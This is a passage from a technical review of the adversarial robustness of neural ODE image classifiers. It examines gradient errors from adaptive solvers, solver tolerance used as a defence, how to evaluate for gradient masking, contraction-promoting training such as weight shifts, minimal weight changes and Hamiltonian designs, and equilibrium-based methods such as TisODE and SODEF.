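$$\frac{dF}{du} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{du}.$$

Solvers usually leave out the second term. According to *GRADSOLVE* (2026), the solver libraries Diffrax and torchode both return the derivative with the accepted step sizes held fixed, and different choices of what to hold fixed give measurably different derivatives. For an exact solution, the second term would be zero because the true end state does not depend on the solver's step sizes. The term grows with the solver's error, so it matters more at a tolerance of 0.1 than at $10^{-7}$.

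The equation $dx/dt = x$ illustrates how much error can come from ignoring changes in step size. Suppose a solver reaches $T = 1$ in two Euler steps of sizes $h$ and $1 - h$, with $h = 0.25/\sqrt{x_0}$, so that larger initial states get a shorter first step. At $x_0 = 1$, the derivative of the computed end state with the steps held fixed is $1.25 \times 1.75 = 2.19$. The full derivative is 2.13, because $h$ also changes with $x_0$. An attacker who uses the first value makes a 3% error, which would not change the gradient sign that FGSM and PGD rely on. A smooth change in step size can mislead these attacks only in directions where the true gradient is already small.

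Rejected steps cause a more abrupt disturbance. If the solver takes one Euler step of size 1, the end state is $2x_0$, and if it takes two half-steps, it is $2.25x_0$. Suppose the error estimate crosses the threshold at $x_0 = 1$. The computed end state then jumps from 2 to 2.25 at that point, so it has no derivative there, and the gradients on either side do not reflect the jump. Huang and colleagues observed such a change in step count at a tolerance of 0.001, where their unmodified neural ODE took three steps at the start of a PGD attack and four after 1,000 iterations.

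If the attacker instead gets the gradient by solving the backward equation, the solver chooses separate steps for it, and the result may not match the forward computation. *New Time Integrators and Capabilities in SUNDIALS Versions 6.2.0-7.4.0* (2025), which describes a solver library, warns that this method may not recover the exact gradient of the discretised problem. *AutoMat* (2020), on simulations of materials, warns that differentiating through the solver's own steps may also give inaccurate derivatives, because the forward equation alone sets the step sizes. It advises against differentiating the step control because doing so adds terms that depend on the discretisation. Leaving those terms out is right when the goal is the derivative of the true solution, but an attacker needs the derivative of what the classifier computes.

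It is less certain how much of Huang and colleagues' result this mechanism explains. They did not measure the error in the gradient, and they trained a separate model for each solver, so the weights differ as well as the steps. They report that a looser tolerance makes the step times shift more during an attack, but their measurements are mixed. Over the first 100 PGD iterations, the largest shift was 0.034 at a tolerance of 0.01 and only 0.009 at a tolerance of 0.1, although the model with the looser tolerance appeared more robust. Adaptive steps also don't always stop PGD. In 2019 experiments by Carrara's group, PGD succeeded on essentially every CIFAR-10 image (budget 0.03, tolerance $10^{-4}$).

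The success of the Carlini–Wagner attack is another puzzle, because it also sends its gradient back through the solver. Huang and colleagues attribute this success to the attack's loss, which uses the difference between class scores. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident. If the backward pass is an adaptive solve, the solver barely controls the error in a gradient far below its absolute tolerance, but it does control the error in the larger gradient of a score difference. This would explain why PGD fails and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds, but nobody has tested it on these models. The PGD figures overstate robustness whether or not this explanation is correct.

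### Why a fixed-step model could still have a lead

Yan and colleagues' models used Euler steps of a fixed size, so adaptive steps cannot explain their lead over CNNs. With fixed steps, differentiating every operation gives the exact gradient of the computed output, apart from rounding. Yan and colleagues' results still seem hard to reconcile with the 0% accuracy under attack that Huang and colleagues found for fixed-step models.

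Much of the gap probably comes from differences in attack strength. On SVHN, Yan and colleagues used only the single-step FGSM to test the models trained on clean images, which can hide weaknesses that a stronger attack would expose. On MNIST, their neural ODE with 20 Euler steps kept 53.4% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, but only 11.8% under PGD at the smaller budget of 0.2. Another of their neural ODEs, trained on FGSM images, kept 99.1% under FGSM at 0.3 but 12.3% under PGD at the same budget.

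The attack budgets also differed. Yan and colleagues used PGD on colour photographs only up to 5/255, while Huang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. Between 3/255 and 5/255, the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' noise-trained neural ODE fell from 50.9% to 27.2% on SVHN and from 29.8% to 12.3% on ImgNet10. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be close to zero at 8/255. The neural ODE could therefore have a real lead at small budgets and still have 0% accuracy at 8/255.

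The fixed-step models also differed. With a step size of 1 on an interval of length 1, Euler's method takes a single step, which makes the block an ordinary residual layer. Ott and colleagues' work on critical step sizes suggests that such a model is not a valid differential equation. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about models that take ten or more small steps. Yan and colleagues also penalised large weights during training, while Huang and colleagues did not. The datasets differed too, and the lead under FGSM ranged from 7 points on CIFAR-10 to 29 on SVHN.

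None of these published comparisons varies one factor at a time. A fixed-step model could also mask gradients in another way, and Yan and colleagues ran no gradient-free attack that would have detected this. Their model's lead under PGD on SVHN, 27.2% against 14.0%, is the best evidence that its advantage is not just an effect of weak attacks. However, the matched comparison on MNIST suggests that a residual network with repeated blocks might close most of the gap.

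### Solver tolerance as a defence

The defender can change the solver's tolerance after training, so the tolerance can also serve as a deliberate defence. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022) first tested attacks where attacker and defender use the same tolerance. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images at every tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to 1. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7% as the tolerance increased.

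The attack's failures on MNIST mean only that the search did not find a misclassified image within its 100 iterations, not that the original images were safe. This version of the attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, and a large enough change can turn any digit into another.

On CIFAR-10, looser tolerances forced the attacker to make larger changes. The reported average change grew from $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $13.7 \times 10^{-5}$. These values are too small to be the Euclidean lengths the paper calls them, but they would make sense as mean squared changes per pixel value. If so, the typical Euclidean length rose from about 0.26 to 0.65, a factor of 2.5. The error on clean images rose from 9.1% to 11.3%.

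The defence looks much better when the attacker and defender use different tolerances. Carrara and colleagues found that 66.2% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks made at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ no longer worked when tested at a tolerance of 1. On MNIST, up to 78.3% failed. An attacker who knows the defender's tolerance can use the same one, so a fixed tolerance offers little protection.

*Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2021) proposed drawing the ODE solver's tolerance at random. The detector classifies each image at several random tolerances and rejects it if too few of the answers agree. When it used 20 tolerances and required all the answers to agree, it accepted about 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 15% of attacked ones. The attacker in this test knew the model but not the detector.

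The equation $dx/dt = x$ also shows why attacks fail at another tolerance. Suppose the classifier chooses class A if the end state exceeds 1, and the input is 0.6. With one Euler step the end state is $2x_0$, so an attacker seeking the smallest change stops just below 0.5, say at 0.499. With two half-steps, 0.499 ends at 1.12, which is back in class A. The attack fails only because it stopped so close to the boundary. An input of 0.36 gives the wrong class with any number of Euler steps, and even with the exact solution, which ends at 0.98, but it requires a shift of 0.24 instead of 0.10.

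The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter that makes it continue until the wrong class scores highest by a chosen margin. An attacker can also average the gradient over many random tolerances before each step. This is a form of expectation over transformation. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) applies that method to a randomised defence and notes that it is not guaranteed to overcome every kind of randomness.

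Neither paper on tolerance tried an attack that averages over several tolerances. The earlier one left attacks on the detector to future work, and the later one lets the attacker choose only one tolerance at a time. Carrara and colleagues expect that an attack covering a wide range of tolerances would need a high budget. That may be true of computation, since averaging over 20 tolerances takes about 20 times as many solves, but there is less reason to expect the attack to need a very large perturbation. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed near 90% at all the random tolerances, so the solutions must mostly agree on the class for inputs some way from the decision boundary. An adversarial image equally far inside the wrong class would probably be misclassified at all of those tolerances. Until someone runs the attack, the published detection rates apply only to attackers who are unaware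 of the defence.

### What a sound test must include

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways a defence can spoil the gradients that attacks use. Neural ODEs can show all three, so a test of a neural ODE has to rule out each one. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because of numerical instability, and adaptive steps can produce them. Stochastic gradients come from randomness, such as a random solver tolerance. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, such as a long integration.

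The first check is whether the gradient is correct. A tester can move the image slightly along the gradient, run the solver again and compare the change in loss with the predicted change. If they disagree, the attack needs a better gradient. One substitute is to keep the trained weights and compute the gradient with a fixed-step solver. SUNDIALS, for instance, offers a backward method for such solvers that gives the exact gradient of the discretised computation. The tester can then try the resulting images on the original classifier with its adaptive solver. This experiment would also have separated the effect of the solver from the effect of the weights in Huang and colleagues' study.

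Plotting the loss around a few images is another check that takes little compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a randomised defence and found a surface so spiky that simple gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. The surface became much smoother when the evaluators switched off the randomness. For a neural ODE, the same plot at several solver tolerances would show whether rejected steps create jumps large enough to matter.

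Attacks should use at least two losses, including one based on score differences, and enough steps and random restarts that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. SONet's accuracy fell from 61.62% with 20 PGD steps to 24.25% with 1,000, so a standard number of steps can be far too few. Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing when the budget is large enough to erase the image, but in Chu and colleagues' results it does not.

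Even AutoAttack can be too weak at its standard settings. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tested several defences on CIFAR-10, including SODEF, which uses a neural ODE. Doubling the steps of the PGD variants and adding restarts lowered SODEF's accuracy by about 9 points, while the other defences lost very little. RayS, an attack that needs no gradients, was stronger than AutoAttack's gradient-based part, and the paper concludes that SODEF masks its gradients. Testers should therefore also run gradient-free attacks with many queries and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

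Transfer attacks are a weaker check. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) made adversarial MNIST images on an ordinary neural ODE and tested them on one trained to be contractive. At a budget of 0.03, the contractive model's accuracy was 89.3% on transferred PGD images and 64.9% under a direct PGD attack. The paper infers that the model does not mask its gradients. The result shows that the gradients are useful to an attacker, but an attack that uses them can beat a transfer attack and still miss many adversarial examples.

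*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five warning signs in a popular checklist for gradient masking, even though masking was the main source of its apparent robustness. Passing the checklist therefore doesn't rule out masking, and only a proof can guarantee a lower bound on robust accuracy.

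Finally, testing a claim about continuous dynamics requires a fair comparison between the neural ODE and a residual network with the same number of parameters, the same number of layer evaluations and the same training. The report should state the solver, its step size or tolerance, and how the attack obtained its gradients, since changing the solver changed one design's result from 0% to 71.20%.

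A defence must be compared with an adversarially trained model before it can be called competitive. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The top entry, a convolutional network published in 2023 and trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, kept 71.07% accuracy, though newer models may have done better. The skew-symmetric design appeared to match that figure with ordinary training when it was tested only with 20-step PGD.

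## Training that limits how fast errors grow

Ordinary training does not limit how much a flow can stretch the difference between two initial states. Several groups have changed training to keep the logarithmic norm $\mu$ below a chosen value, so the difference grows by at most a factor of $e^{\mu T}$ by time $T$. These methods control the distance between neighbouring trajectories but do not constrain where they end.

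### Finding the worst growth rate

For the dynamics $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax + b)$, with Jacobian $DA$, a bound for all states has to cover every combination of the activation slopes in the diagonal matrix $D$. If they range from $m$ to 1, the number to compute is

$$\mu^\star = \max_{m \le D_{ii} \le 1} \mu(DA).$$

Guglielmi and colleagues treat this as an eigenvalue optimisation problem. One of their examples is the matrix

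$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both slopes are 1, the rate is −0.92 and every difference shrinks. If the slopes are 0.1 and 1, the rate is +0.15 and some differences grow.

The rate is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum lies at a corner, where each slope equals either $m$ or 1. The number of corners grows from four with two coordinates to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ with 64, which is too many to check, so the algorithm uses the derivatives of the rate to search for a maximum. Let $x$ be the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $DA$, and let $z = Ax$. The derivative of the rate with respect to slope $i$ is $x_i z_i$, so the algorithm raises the slopes for which this product is positive and lowers the others until each reaches 1 or $m$.

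Such a climb can stop at a corner that does not give the worst rate. In the example with $m = 0.1$, the rate is −0.09 when both slopes are 0.1, and raising either slope slightly lowers it. A climb that started there would stop there and falsely indicate contraction, since the true worst rate is +0.15. Guglielmi and colleagues give a three-dimensional example with local maxima of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. The computed rate is therefore a good estimate of the worst case but not a proven bound.

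An outer loop then uses Newton's method to find $m^\star$, the smallest $m$ for which the worst rate is still zero. It takes about five steps on average. In the two-dimensional example $m^\star$ is 0.20, so an activation function whose slope can fall to 0.1 does not guarantee contraction with these weights.

### Shifting the weights during training

To make the classifier contractive, Guglielmi and colleagues run this check at initialisation and after every training step. If $m^\star$ exceeds the activation function's smallest slope (0.1 in their network), they subtract from $A$ the smallest multiple of the identity matrix that lowers $m^\star$ to 0.1.

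This correction can also shrink differences that the classifier needs to tell the classes apart. In the two-dimensional example, removing a possible growth rate of 0.15 requires a shift of 0.86, because a slope of 0.1 in one coordinate reduces the shift's effect there to a tenth. Where both slopes are 1, the shift has its full effect, and differences now shrink at a rate of at least 1.78, so at most 17% of a difference between two inputs remains after one time unit.

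The MNIST network consists of a linear layer that maps 784 pixels to 64 numbers, a flow up to $T = 1$ and a linear readout. The solver is Euler's method with steps of 0.05, and the only attack is FGSM. The table compares an ordinary neural ODE, the shifted one, and one with the non-expansive field $-A^{\top}\sigma(Ax+b)$.

| FGSM budget | Ordinary | Shifted weights | Non-expansive field |
|---|---|---|---|
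| 0 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| 0.02 | 89.3% | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| 0.04 | 65.6% | 80.5% | 63.8% |
| 0.06 | 34.3% | 57.7% | 35.7% |

The shift lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.2 points and raises it by 23 points at the largest perturbation budget. At that budget, the non-expansive field is hardly more robust than the ordinary one, even though its flow never increases the distance between two states. The layers around the flow are probably the reason, since this training does not constrain the linear layer that produces the initial state.

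Guglielmi and colleagues also varied the solver's step size. They suggest that contraction weakens at a step size of about 0.33, where the solver takes only three steps. In their results, coarse steps mainly reduce clean accuracy, from 97.0% at a step size of 0.01 to 94.7%. At a perturbation budget of 0.06, the coarsest solver has the highest accuracy, 63.5% compared with 58.8%.

### Changing the weights as little as possible

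Subtracting a multiple of the identity affects every direction, including those in which differences were not growing. Suppose all slopes are 1, $A$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0, and the target rate is 1. The shift subtracts 2 from both entries, which become 1 and −2. Subtracting 2 from the first entry alone also meets the target and leaves the second direction unchanged. In 64 dimensions, if only one diagonal entry is above the target, again by 2, the shift has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 16, while the smallest sufficient change has a norm of 2.

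Given a target rate $\bar\mu$, De Marinis and colleagues look for the smallest change $\Delta$ to $A$, measured in the Frobenius norm, that makes the worst rate of $D(A + \Delta)$ equal $\bar\mu$. They write $\Delta = sE$, where $E$ has norm 1 and $s$ is the size of the change, and search for $E$ and $s$ separately.

The inner loop keeps $s$ fixed and looks for the best direction $E$. It first finds the worst slopes $D_\star$ and then reduces

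$$F_s(E) = \frac12 \sum_i \max\{\lambda_i - \bar\mu,\ 0\}^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $D_\star(A + sE)$. Only eigenvalues above the target contribute. If $x_i$ is the unit eigenvector for $\lambda_i$, the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

$$G = \sum_i \max\{\lambda_i - \bar\mu,\ 0\}\; D_\star x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The algorithm takes a small step against this gradient, rescales $E$ to norm 1, updates the worst slopes and repeats until $F_s$ stops falling.

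The outer loop tunes $s$. Let $f(s)$ be the smallest value that the inner loop reaches. If it is above zero, the change is still too small, and Newton's method gives the next size:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \frac{f(s)}{\|G\|_F}.$$

Because $f$ is a sum of squares, it flattens out near zero, so each step only halves the remaining error. The sizes approach the solution from below. The inner loop can again settle on a local optimum, so the change it finds may not be the smallest possible.

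De Marinis and colleagues first train an ordinary neural ODE, then correct the matrix $A$, freeze it, and train the other parameters again. This roughly doubles the training time. The correction takes a few seconds for a 64 by 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 by 1,000 one.

In the second round, they also hold the norms of the extractor's layers at their earlier values and set the norm of the readout matrix to 1. With these limits and the bound on $\mu$, the network can raise its margins only by separating the classes better, not by enlarging its weights, as Kuehn and Wöhrer's readout did when it compensated for the penalty on finite-time Lyapunov exponents.

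### Results on four datasets

The table gives test accuracy with no attack and under FGSM at a middle budget and the largest budget. One version of the minimal change may alter any entry of $A$, and the other may alter only the diagonal. The last two columns show De Marinis and colleagues' own versions of the identity shift and the non-expansive field.

| Data and budget | Ordinary | Minimal change, any entry | Minimal change, diagonal | Identity shift | Non-expansive field |
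|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, 0.06 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| MNIST, 0.12 | 6.2% | 46.9% | 46.7% | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| FashionMNIST, 0 | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.03 | 42.0% | 65.1% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.06 | 10.9% | 44.0% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 74.6% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
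| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 50.7% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 32.1% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| SVHN, 0 | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| SVHN, 0.006 | 57.2% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, 0.012 | 28.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 48.2% | 47.9% |

The table cannot show that the minimal change improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy, though its results give that impression. De Marinis and colleagues chose the target rate separately for each budget, by cross-validation on the training data, so the model with 97.7% accuracy on clean MNIST images may have a much looser bound than the one with 46.9% at a budget of 0.12. A real classifier needs a single set of weights, and the table does not give the clean accuracy of the models selected for strong attacks.

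The comparison also does not isolate the effect of changing $A$. The corrected model gets a second round of training with fixed norms, which could explain some of the gain, including the extra 1.6 points on clean CIFAR-10 images. A fair control would get the same second round with $A$ unchanged.

The smallest weight change does not always work best. On FashionMNIST, the simple identity shift does slightly better than the minimal change that can alter any entry, at budgets of 0.02 and above. This suggests that a small weight change does not guarantee a small loss of useful information.

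All the attacks in this study take a single step. Besides FGSM, De Marinis and colleagues used FGM, its Euclidean counterpart, which moves the image along the gradient itself. The results were similar, with 48.0% for the minimal change and 33.4% for the ordinary model on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean length of 0.21. They did not use PGD, Carlini–Wagner or AutoAttack, and did not name the solver or report the spread over repeated runs. The largest FGSM budget on CIFAR-10, 0.006, is about one and a half brightness levels, a fifth of the usual 8/255. The results support lower sensitivity to small one-step attacks but provide little evidence of robustness at the usual budget.

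### What a tighter bound costs

De Marinis and colleagues also compared models with target rates of 0, 1 and 2, which let the flow stretch differences by factors of at most 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Lowering the target improved accuracy under FGSM but reduced clean accuracy. At higher targets, both accuracies approached those of the ordinary model.

Ruling out all growth with the non-expansive field lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points on MNIST, 4.9 on FashionMNIST and 1.0 on SVHN, but raises it by 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The difference probably comes from the feature extractors. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the extractor is a single linear layer, so only the flow can separate the classes nonlinearly. The networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN have three convolutional layers with nonlinear activations before the flow, so they can separate the classes earlier. Those layers may also enlarge differences between inputs,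 so a small loss of accuracy does not show that the whole classifier is stable.

Whether a non-expansive model is worth using depends on the strength of the attack. On MNIST, the ordinary model is more accurate at an attack budget of 0.02, with 92.1% against 86.5%, but the non-expansive model is more accurate at 0.04, with 81.1% against 74.7%.

### Contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs

Correcting the weights repeatedly is unnecessary if every setting of the weights gives a contracting flow. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate proposed such a design in *Robust classification using contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs* (2022). A Hamiltonian system moves according to the gradient of an energy function $H$, as a frictionless pendulum does. With damping, such a system can take the form

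$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (S - \gamma I)\,\nabla H(x),$$

where $S$ is antisymmetric and $\gamma$ is the strength of the damping. The energy falls along every trajectory, but this alone does not bring two trajectories closer together. The antisymmetric part can still pull them apart when the curvature of $H$ differs between directions.

Stronger damping can prevent this. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of $H$ always lie between $c_1 > 0$ and $c_2$. The logarithmic norm then satisfies

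$$\mu \le -\gamma c_1 + \tfrac12\,\|S\|\,(c_2 - c_1).$$

Any damping above 0.5 makes the flow contract when $\|S\| = 1$, $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$. If the curvature were the same in all directions, any positive damping would be enough. Training can adjust the weights freely within these limits, and the flow still contracts at every stage.

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, by the same three researchers, notes that the Hamiltonian design is hard to extend to other neural ODEs, including convolutional ones, and proposes penalties for those.

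### Penalties that promote contraction

The most general of these penalties computes the Jacobian at the states that the training images pass through and adds to the loss wherever the contraction condition fails. It promotes contraction only near those trajectories. It also takes a lot of computation, because every training step needs the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at many states.

A cheaper penalty uses only the weights. For $dx/dt = \sigma(Wx + b)$ with activation slopes between $\kappa$ and 1, the flow contracts if every diagonal weight is negative and satisfies

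$$2\kappa\,|W_{ii}| > \rho + \sum_{j \ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big).$$

This follows from Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The paper equates the contraction rate with $\rho$, but its condition on the Jacobian gives $\mu \le -\rho/2$, which guarantees a rate of only $\rho/2$.

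In a convolutional network with eight feature maps of 28 by 28 values, $W$ has about 39 million entries, but the 3 by 3 filters that define it contain only 576 weights. Every diagonal entry of $W$ equals the central weight of one of the filters, and the absolute values of the filter weights bound the sums in the condition, so the penalty can be computed from the filters alone.

The condition is strict. In the experiments $\kappa$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 2, so each diagonal weight must be below −10 even without connections to other coordinates. Each unit of total connection weight lowers the limit by another 5. A penalty encourages the weights to meet the condition but does not guarantee that they will, and the paper does not report whether the trained filters met it.

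The networks have one convolutional layer before the flow and one fully connected layer after it, and the penalty applies to neither. The solver is Euler's method with ten steps of 0.01, up to $T = 0.1$. The evaluation uses FGSM and PGD attacks but not Carlini–Wagner or AutoAttack. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over ten training runs.

| Data and test | Ordinary | With penalty |
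|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98 ± 0.3% | 98 ± 0.1% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.01 | 92 ± 2% | 95 ± 0.4% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.02 | 67 ± 8% | 86 ± 2% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.03 | 42 ± 9% | 68 ± 4% |
| MNIST, PGD 0.01 | 91 ± 3% | 95 ± 0.4% |
| MNIST, PGD 0.02 | 63 ± 12% | 86 ± 2% |
| MNIST, PGD 0.03 | 36 ± 11% | 66 ± 4% |
| FashionMNIST, clean | 88 ± 0.1% | 88 ± 0.2% |
| FashionMNIST, FGSM 0.01 | 63 ± 1% | 72 ± 1% |
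| FashionMNIST, FGSM 0.02 | 31 ± 1% | 49 ± 2% |
| FashionMNIST, FGSM 0.03 | 13 ± 1% | 28 ± 2% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD 0.01 | 62 ± 1% | 71 ± 1% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD 0.02 | 29 ± 1% | 47 ± 3% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD 0.03 | 11 ± 1% | 26 ± 2% |

The accuracy gains of 30 points on MNIST and 15 on FashionMNIST under PGD at 0.03 are far too large to be chance. Accuracy on clean images does not fall measurably. PGD lowers the penalised models' accuracy by at most 2 points more than FGSM does, and the solver's fixed steps rule out the gradient masking that adaptive solvers can cause. These results are better evidence than those of the two studies that used only one-step attacks, although the paper does not give the number of PGD steps.

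It is less clear that contraction causes the gain. With $\rho = 2$ and $T = 0.1$, the condition guarantees only that differences shrink by about 10%, though they may shrink more where the slopes are above their minimum. When the researchers raised $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15, the guaranteed shrinkage factor fell from 0.995 to 0.47, yet average accuracy hardly changed, with or without an attack. The penalty also shrinks most of the filter weights, so ordinary weight decay might achieve some of the same gain, but the paper does not include that comparison.

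### Fragile starting points

The ordinary models in these studies are unusually easy to attack. The convolutional model's accuracy on MNIST drops to 65 ± 23% under Gaussian pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty raises this to 94 ± 4%. The 23-point standard deviation shows how strongly the result depends on the training run, which is a reason for caution about single runs. Guglielmi and colleagues and De Marinis and colleagues report accuracies of 34.3% and 49.5%, respectively, for ordinary MNIST networks of the same basic design at the same FGSM perturbation size of 0.06.

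An ordinary residual network trained without any of these methods may be far more robust than the model with the contraction penalty. In 2019 tests by Carrara and colleagues, PGD at a budget of 0.05 succeeded on only 4% of the MNIST images that such a network had classified correctly. The model with the contraction penalty misclassifies 34% of all test images at a budget of 0.03. This comparison assumes that the studies scale pixel values in the same way.

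The residual network was also larger and built differently, so the comparison does not rule out a benefit from limiting error growth. So far, the methods have improved weak classifiers. To test whether they can improve a strong one, researchers would have to apply them to a network that already withstands PGD at these budgets, or combine them with adversarial training.

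## Training that shapes the basins of attraction

Another group of methods trains the vector field so that a clean state and its perturbed neighbours settle in the same place, or at least in places with the same class. These methods aim to control where trajectories end, which limiting how fast differences grow does not do. Most of them try to fix a weakness in an earlier one.

### TisODE: less motion after the reading time

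Yan and colleagues followed their comparison with convolutional networks with a method called TisODE (time-invariant steady neural ODE). It removes time from the inputs of $f$ and adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$L_{ss} = \sum_i \left\| \int_T^{2T} |f(x_i(t))|\,dt \right\|,$$

where $x_i$ is the trajectory of training image $i$ and the bars inside the integral take the absolute value of each coordinate. The penalty is small if the state has almost stopped by time $T$ and stays where it is until $2T$. The solver has to run twice as far during training to compute it.

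The justification relies on the vector field no longer depending on time. A trajectory that starts at $x(T')$, a later point on the clean trajectory, therefore follows the same path and ends at $x(T+T')$. For any $T'$ up to $T$, the penalty limits the distance between this end state and the clean one, $x(T)$.

This bound covers only perturbed states on the clean trajectory, but an attacker can choose others. In the bistable equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$, the trajectory from 0.05 passes only through states above 0.05, which are further from the decision boundary. Its penalty at $T = 5$ is 0.009, yet shifting the initial state from 0.05 to −0.01 changes the class. When the state has thousands of coordinates, the clean trajectory is only one curve among all the states an attacker can reach.

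The penalty is also zero at an unstable equilibrium, such as 0 in this equation.

The measured gains are small. The table compares TisODE with the ordinary neural ODE, with both models trained on clean and noisy images.

| Data and attack | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, FGSM 8/255 | 34.7% | 38.2% |
| SVHN, PGD 5/255 | 27.2% | 28.2% |
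| ImgNet10, FGSM 5/255 | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| ImgNet10, PGD 5/255 | 12.3% | 14.5% |

Under PGD, the largest gain in any test is 2.7 points, and the gain on SVHN is within the spread between training runs. TisODE also drops the time input as well as adding the penalty, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with other defences. When each image was randomly resized and padded, a convolutional network reached 55.5% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at 0.3, and TisODE reached 66.0%. Some of that difference may come from using any neural ODE instead of a convolutional network, rather than from TisODE in particular. Random resizing also makes the gradient noisy, so the true accuracy of both models may be lower.

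### SODEF: a stable equilibrium at every clean feature

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces SODEF, which adds the stability that TisODE lacks. SODEF trains the feature extractor and the vector field together so that the initial state of every clean image is a stable equilibrium. A clean state then stays where it is, and a slightly perturbed one should return to it.

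For one image with initial state $x_0$, let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at $x_0$. The loss is

$$\ell + \alpha_1 \|f(x_0)\| + \alpha_2 \exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \alpha_3 \exp\Big(\sum_i \big(\textstyle\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}| - |J_{ii}|\big)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and the $\alpha$'s are weights. The second term pushes the speed at $x_0$ towards zero, which makes $x_0$ an equilibrium. The last two concern its stability. If every diagonal entry of $J$ is negative and larger in size than the sum of the other entries in its row, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and small perturbations eventually decay. Training can encourage this without computing any eigenvalues.

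The penalties sum over the rows of the Jacobian, so a few very stable coordinates can keep them small even when another coordinate is unstable. For a diagonal Jacobian with entries −10 and 1, both exponentials are below 0.0002, but differences in the second coordinate grow.

The readout is fixed before training. Its rows are unit vectors, one per class, chosen so that the largest cosine between any two is as small as possible. For ten classes that cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. An end state exactly at its class vector must then move 0.745 before the class changes, compared with 0.707 if the vectors were at right angles, so the wider angle adds little by itself. Fixing the readout matters more because it prevents training from moving two class vectors close together.

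The eigenvalue condition does not constrain the size of the basin. The earlier equation has equilibria at −1, 0.999 and 1. If we multiply its right-hand side by 1,000, the Jacobian at 1 becomes −2, a strongly stable value, but the basin stays as small as before.

The equilibria also limit the size of each other's basins. An asymptotically stable equilibrium cannot have another equilibrium in its basin, because a state that starts at the second stays there. If two clean images have initial states 0.2 apart and both are stable equilibria, a push of 0.1 towards the other is enough to move at least one of them out of its basin. The more densely the clean features of a class fill a region, the smaller their separate basins become. Leaving that class would still require crossing many basins with the same label, so small basins need not mean a small distance to a wrong class, and the stability condition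 does not measure that distance.

With ordinary training, SODEF kept 45.25% accuracy under PGD on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 55.59% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to normalised pixel values, which have been divided by a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25, so 0.1 corresponds to about five or six brightness levels.

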